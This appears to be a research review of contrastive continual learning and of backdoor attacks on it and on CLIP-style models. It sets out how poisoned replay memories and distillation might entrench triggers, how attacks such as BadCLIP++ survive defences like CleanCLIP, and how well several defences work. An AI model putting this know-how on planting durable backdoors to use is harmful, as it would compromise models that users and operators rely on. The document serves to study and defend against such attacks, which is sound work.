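Cha, Lee and Shin (2021) started this line of work with *Co2L*. They reasoned that a model forgets features it no longer needs. For example, colour is enough to tell apples from bananas, but it is little use once the model has to tell apples from strawberries. Contrastive learning tends to produce features that suit many tasks, so they expected models trained with it to forget less.

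To check this, they trained encoders on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, with no protection against forgetting. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on data from all the tasks so far. Average accuracy on earlier tasks was 66% with contrastive training and 22% with ordinary supervised training.

Their method, Co2L, adds a replay memory and a distillation term, which compares the model with a copy saved at the end of the previous task. The loss is

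$$L=L_{\text{con}}+\lambda L_{\text{rel}}$$

where λ sets how much the old arrangement of embeddings counts. The first part is a contrastive loss that uses labels:

$$L_{\text{con}}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{-1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

Each batch mixes new and replayed pictures, with two altered copies of each. S is the set of new pictures in the batch, and P_i contains the other pictures with the same label as picture i. The vector z_i is the output of the projection head, a small extra network applied to picture i's embedding, scaled to length one.

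This loss pulls new pictures of the same class together and pushes them away from all other pictures, including replayed ones. It never pulls replayed pictures towards one another, because Cha and colleagues wanted to avoid overfitting to the few pictures in memory.

The second part preserves the old relations between embeddings:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\kappa}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\kappa}},\qquad L_{\text{rel}}=-\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}p^{\text{old}}_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

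Here p_ij measures how similar picture i is to picture j compared with the rest of the batch, and κ is a temperature. The saved copy supplies p^old, using its own temperature.

Suppose the old model gives one picture the values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three others. If the new model gives the same values, that picture adds about 0.80 to the loss, the minimum possible. If the new model swaps the first two values, the picture adds 1.43. The loss depends only on the relations between pictures, so rotating the whole embedding space would not change it.

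After training the encoder, Cha and colleagues freeze it and train a classifier on the newest task and the replay memory. The table shows accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes for four versions of the method. All four versions had 200 stored pictures for training the classifier, but only two versions also replayed those pictures when training the encoder.

| Replay during encoder training | Distillation | Accuracy |
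|---|---|---|
| No | No | 53.3% |
| Yes | No | 53.6% |
| No | Yes | 58.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 65.6% |

Replay by itself added almost nothing. Most of the benefit came from distillation, which worked better when it had old pictures to compare.

Co2L stores a random selection of pictures. *Contrastive Continual Learning with Importance Sampling and Prototype-Instance Relation Distillation* (Li, Azizov and colleagues, 2024) instead selects hard negatives, samples whose encoder representations are hard to separate from those of other classes. Its distillation term preserves the relations between samples and a representative point for each class. With a selection rule like this, a poisoned sample's chance of entering the memory depends on where the encoder places it.

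### Would a backdoor become entrenched?

Tim and Kuniyilh (2026) argue in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* that replay and distillation would both help an attacker. They focus on the Internet of Things (networked sensors and other devices), where models may go a long time without a full reset.

Tim and Kuniyilh argue that once a poisoned sample enters the replay memory, the contrastive loss pulls it towards the target class each time training reuses it. Distillation preserves the relations between old embeddings, so it also keeps triggered samples next to the target class. They expect backdoors to fade sooner in ordinary continual learning, because it mainly protects the model's outputs and lets the embeddings shift.

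The paper reports no experiment. Its table rates the persistence of backdoors in the embeddings as "moderate" for ordinary continual learning and "high" for contrastive continual learning, but these ratings are the researchers' own judgement. The paper also says that empirical studies have demonstrated the reinforcing effect, but it cites none, and it then says that it is unclear when a backdoor would fade.

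The replay part of the argument doesn't fit Co2L well. Co2L uses replayed pictures only as negatives, so its contrastive loss never pulls a stored triggered picture towards the target class. The argument would fit a version that treats old and new pictures alike, but Cha and colleagues found that version less accurate than Co2L (60.5% against 65.6%).

The part about distillation is more convincing. If a batch contains a stored triggered picture and clean pictures of the target class, the distillation term penalises any change in their relative similarity. But the term only applies to pictures in the batch, so it directly protects the trigger only if the memory contains triggered pictures.

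A small memory may not contain any poisoned pictures. Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to 10% of the target class's pictures, or 1% of CIFAR-10. A memory of 200 pictures has 20 from each class, so about two of them carry the trigger, and there is a 12% chance that none do. If the attacker poisons only 1% of the class, that chance rises to 82%. An attacker who can write to the memory avoids this problem by putting poisoned pictures there directly.

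The argument can also be compatible with the fading that Guo and colleagues saw in ordinary backdoors. Their model used LwF, which has no replay memory and applies distillation only to the new task's pictures, none of which carried the trigger. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a system that keeps replaying triggered pictures.

A poisoned memory could also corrupt Co2L's final classifier, which Tim and Kuniyilh don't discuss. Co2L trains it partly on stored pictures and their labels, so a few triggered pictures could teach the classifier to respond to the trigger even if the encoder had partly forgotten it.

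However, Cha and colleagues' explanation for why contrastive features last may not apply to triggers. They expect features to survive because later tasks reuse them, but clean later tasks don't use triggers.

The four versions of Co2L in the table above would make a good test of the argument. Researchers could plant a backdoor in the first task, fill the memory with either clean or partly poisoned samples, and measure the attack success rate after every task.

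### What related experiments measure

The experiment in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, 2026) doesn't test the argument. The model classifies network traffic and has no contrastive loss or replay memory. It uses synaptic intelligence, which protects important weights much as EWC does. Its two "tasks" are normal and anomalous traffic, and the researchers did not train it on further tasks to see whether the backdoor lasted.

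They report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.7 on triggered data when 20% of the normal training records carried the trigger. They count this as success but give no comparable figure for an unpoisoned model. The paper also repeats the argument about replay and contrastive learning, but this is not independent support because Kuniyilh co-wrote both papers.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what replay does without a contrastive loss. It tests several methods that store old samples, using supervised models and task sequences in which any task could contain poison. The table shows the attack success rate of BadNets.

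| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 13.1% | 45.1% | 28.2% |
| DER++ | 33.6% | 40.7% | 22.1% |
| GEM | 47.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| ER-ACE | 52.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Storing old samples evidently doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor, since the two methods with the highest rates on CIFAR-10 had the lowest on the other datasets. However, each figure comes from a single run, and some look unreliable. For example, the clean accuracy of DER++ on CIFAR-100 was 40% without poison and 62% under another attack, but poison shouldn't raise accuracy that much. The experiment also doesn't measure how long an old backdoor survives, because new poison could arrive with each task.

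### Further training of backdoored CLIP models

Bansal and colleagues showed that a CLIP-style model can keep its backdoor through further contrastive training, even without a replay memory or distillation. They trained models on 3 million image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model for ten passes through 100,000 clean pairs, using the ordinary CLIP loss, a self-supervised loss, or both (their defence, CleanCLIP). The table shows attack success rates for four triggers.

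| Training on clean pairs | Patch | Blended-in picture | Slight warping | Clean-label patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% |
| Self-supervised loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| CleanCLIP | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

The CLIP loss alone hardly weakened the backdoors. None of the clean pairs contained the trigger, so the loss did not directly penalize the model for responding to it. But this was a mild test of persistence, because the clean pairs came from the same collection as the original training data and the learning rate was a fiftieth of the original. A new task with different images might change the encoder more.

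CleanCLIP minimises

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{self}}$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The second part uses two contrastive losses, one that matches each image to an altered copy of itself and another that does the same for captions. Bansal and colleagues argue that learning about images and captions separately breaks the false link between the trigger and the target's name.

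Both parts are necessary. Without the CLIP loss, the model also lost some of its ability to match images with captions, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 19% to between 11% and 13%. With CleanCLIP, accuracy stayed between 18% and 19%.

CleanCLIP also largely restored the embeddings, raising the average cosine similarity between images with and without the trigger from 0.19 to about 0.72, compared with 0.80 for a clean model.

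CleanCLIP also worked on a stronger model. Bansal and colleagues planted a backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on partly poisoned data, then applied CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 17%, and zero-shot accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

The amount of clean data matters more for some triggers than for others. After CleanCLIP, the patch still worked 53% of the time with 10,000 pairs and 50% with 50,000. The warping trigger worked less than 0.2% of the time with either amount. The source matters too. When Bansal and colleagues took the clean pairs from the COCO dataset, the patch worked 29% of the time and the blended-in picture never did. With pairs from the SBU Captions dataset, the rates were 2.5% and 20%.

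Fine-tuning on labelled data removed the backdoors more reliably. After Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time for all four triggers. This method requires labels for the user's own task, which many continual learning systems lack.

CleanCLIP depends on its training data being clean. When Bansal and colleagues used the same combined loss to train a model on poisoned data from the start, three of the four attacks still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. A continual learning system that replays poisoned samples also trains on poisoned data, so adding the self-supervised loss would probably not protect it.

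### Backdoors built to survive fine-tuning

Some attacks survive CleanCLIP. Siyuan Liang and colleagues developed BadCLIP and later extended it to BadCLIP++. Both attacks assume an attacker who can poison the training data or control the training. The paper *BadCLIP++* compares how well these two attacks and several older ones survive further training of OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

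Besides CleanCLIP, the comparison includes CleanerCLIP, a later defence that augments the training data at the level of meaning, and TSC, which uses symmetries in the model's weights. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% | 93.9% |
| Blended-in picture | 99.6% | 57.9% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 96.5% |
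| Slight warping | 98.4% | 32.5% | 14.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% | 96.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% | 99.99% |

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning considerably weakened the three older attacks, but it had little effect on similar triggers in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Liang and colleagues added the backdoors to an already trained model, while Bansal and colleagues trained theirs on poisoned data from the start. A backdoor's survival in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it would survive in the other.

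CleanerCLIP nearly eliminated BadCLIP, so a backdoor that survives one defence may fail against another. None of the four methods stopped BadCLIP++. But Liang and colleagues tested the defences against their own attack, and an independent group might have tuned those defences differently.

They also tested whether each backdoor still worked after a new classifier was trained on the frozen image embeddings. On ImageNet, BadNets' success rate fell to 0.2%, while BadCLIP still worked 76% of the time and BadCLIP++ 87%. Tim and Kuniyilh predicted that triggers in the embedding space could survive a change of classifier. This was true of BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, but the other eleven attacks in the comparison had success rates below 2%.

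EftCLIP, the repair method in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, looks for the trigger before fine-tuning, then increases the share of clean training pairs that have the labels affected by the trigger. Its trigger detection rates were between 87% and 90% on two datasets, but these rates don't measure false alarms. The paper criticises CleanCLIP for using more data than necessary, yet EftCLIP's stated set-up uses the same amounts, 100,000 pairs for the smaller model and 250,000 for OpenAI's.

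### Safeguards for the combined setting

Tim and Kuniyilh propose checking the clusters in the embedding space, screening the replay memory and deliberately forgetting suspicious associations. Researchers have tried versions of all three in other settings, but apparently not in a contrastive model that learns a sequence of tasks.

A cluster check would look for an unusually tight group inside a class, or for a sudden change in the spread of a class. Lin and colleagues do something similar for each new task in supervised continual learning. They divide each class into two clusters, using the embeddings of a frozen pretrained encoder, and treat the tighter cluster as suspicious. They leave the class whole if the clusters are similar in size and the class is not unusually large. They then relabel some of the suspicious pictures and return them to the training data.

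The proof that the clusters separate clean from poisoned pictures assumes that the two groups' centres are far apart relative to their spread. This assumption could fail in image-only contrastive training, which often mixes poisoned pictures with the target class. An encoder that keeps learning is also harder to check than a frozen one, because ordinary new tasks change its clusters too.

Tim and Kuniyilh suggest screening the memory by removing outliers, but they acknowledge that a small memory gives a detector little data. If two of 20 pictures from a class contain the trigger, they may look isolated, which could help the kind of local-outlier test that works on CLIP-style models. But two unusual clean pictures would look isolated too. The right threshold for an outlier may also depend on the loss. Cha and colleagues found that Co2L's version of the contrastive loss spread the stored pictures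 widely across their classes, while the standard version packed them together.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on deliberate forgetting. It treats the clean task, the backdoor and its removal as three tasks in a sequence. The removal task should change the weights along the direction in which learning the backdoor moved them, and the clean task should depend on that direction as little as possible. The method alters clean pictures so that they resemble triggered ones to the model, then trains the model to classify them correctly.

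Across eight attacks on supervised CIFAR-10 classifiers, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.6% to 1.4%, but it also reduced average clean accuracy from 89.9% to 85.6%. Clean accuracy fell more when clean and backdoor features overlapped, dropping from 88.8% to 78.3% for one clean-label attack. The same overlap could cause a similar loss of accuracy when backdoors are removed from contrastive models.

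To test whether the backdoors could return, Zhu, Wei and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned the cleaned models on data that contained a few poisoned samples. The average attack success rate rose from 10.8% to 77.7% for models cleaned with SAU, an earlier defence, and from 3.9% to 12.5% for models cleaned with their own method. A low attack success rate right after cleaning therefore doesn't mean that the backdoor is gone, and a few poisoned samples left in a replay memory might bring it back.

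Tim and Kuniyilh suggest gentler ways to forget, such as periodically resetting the projection head or reducing the weight of distillation. Resetting the head alone would probably do little in Co2L, because the classifier uses the encoder's output before it reaches the head. The distillation term would also train the new head to reproduce the old relations, including any the backdoor created. Reducing the weight of distillation avoids this problem but lets the model forget useful knowledge too. When Cha and colleagues removed distillation but kept the replay memory, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 12 percentage points.
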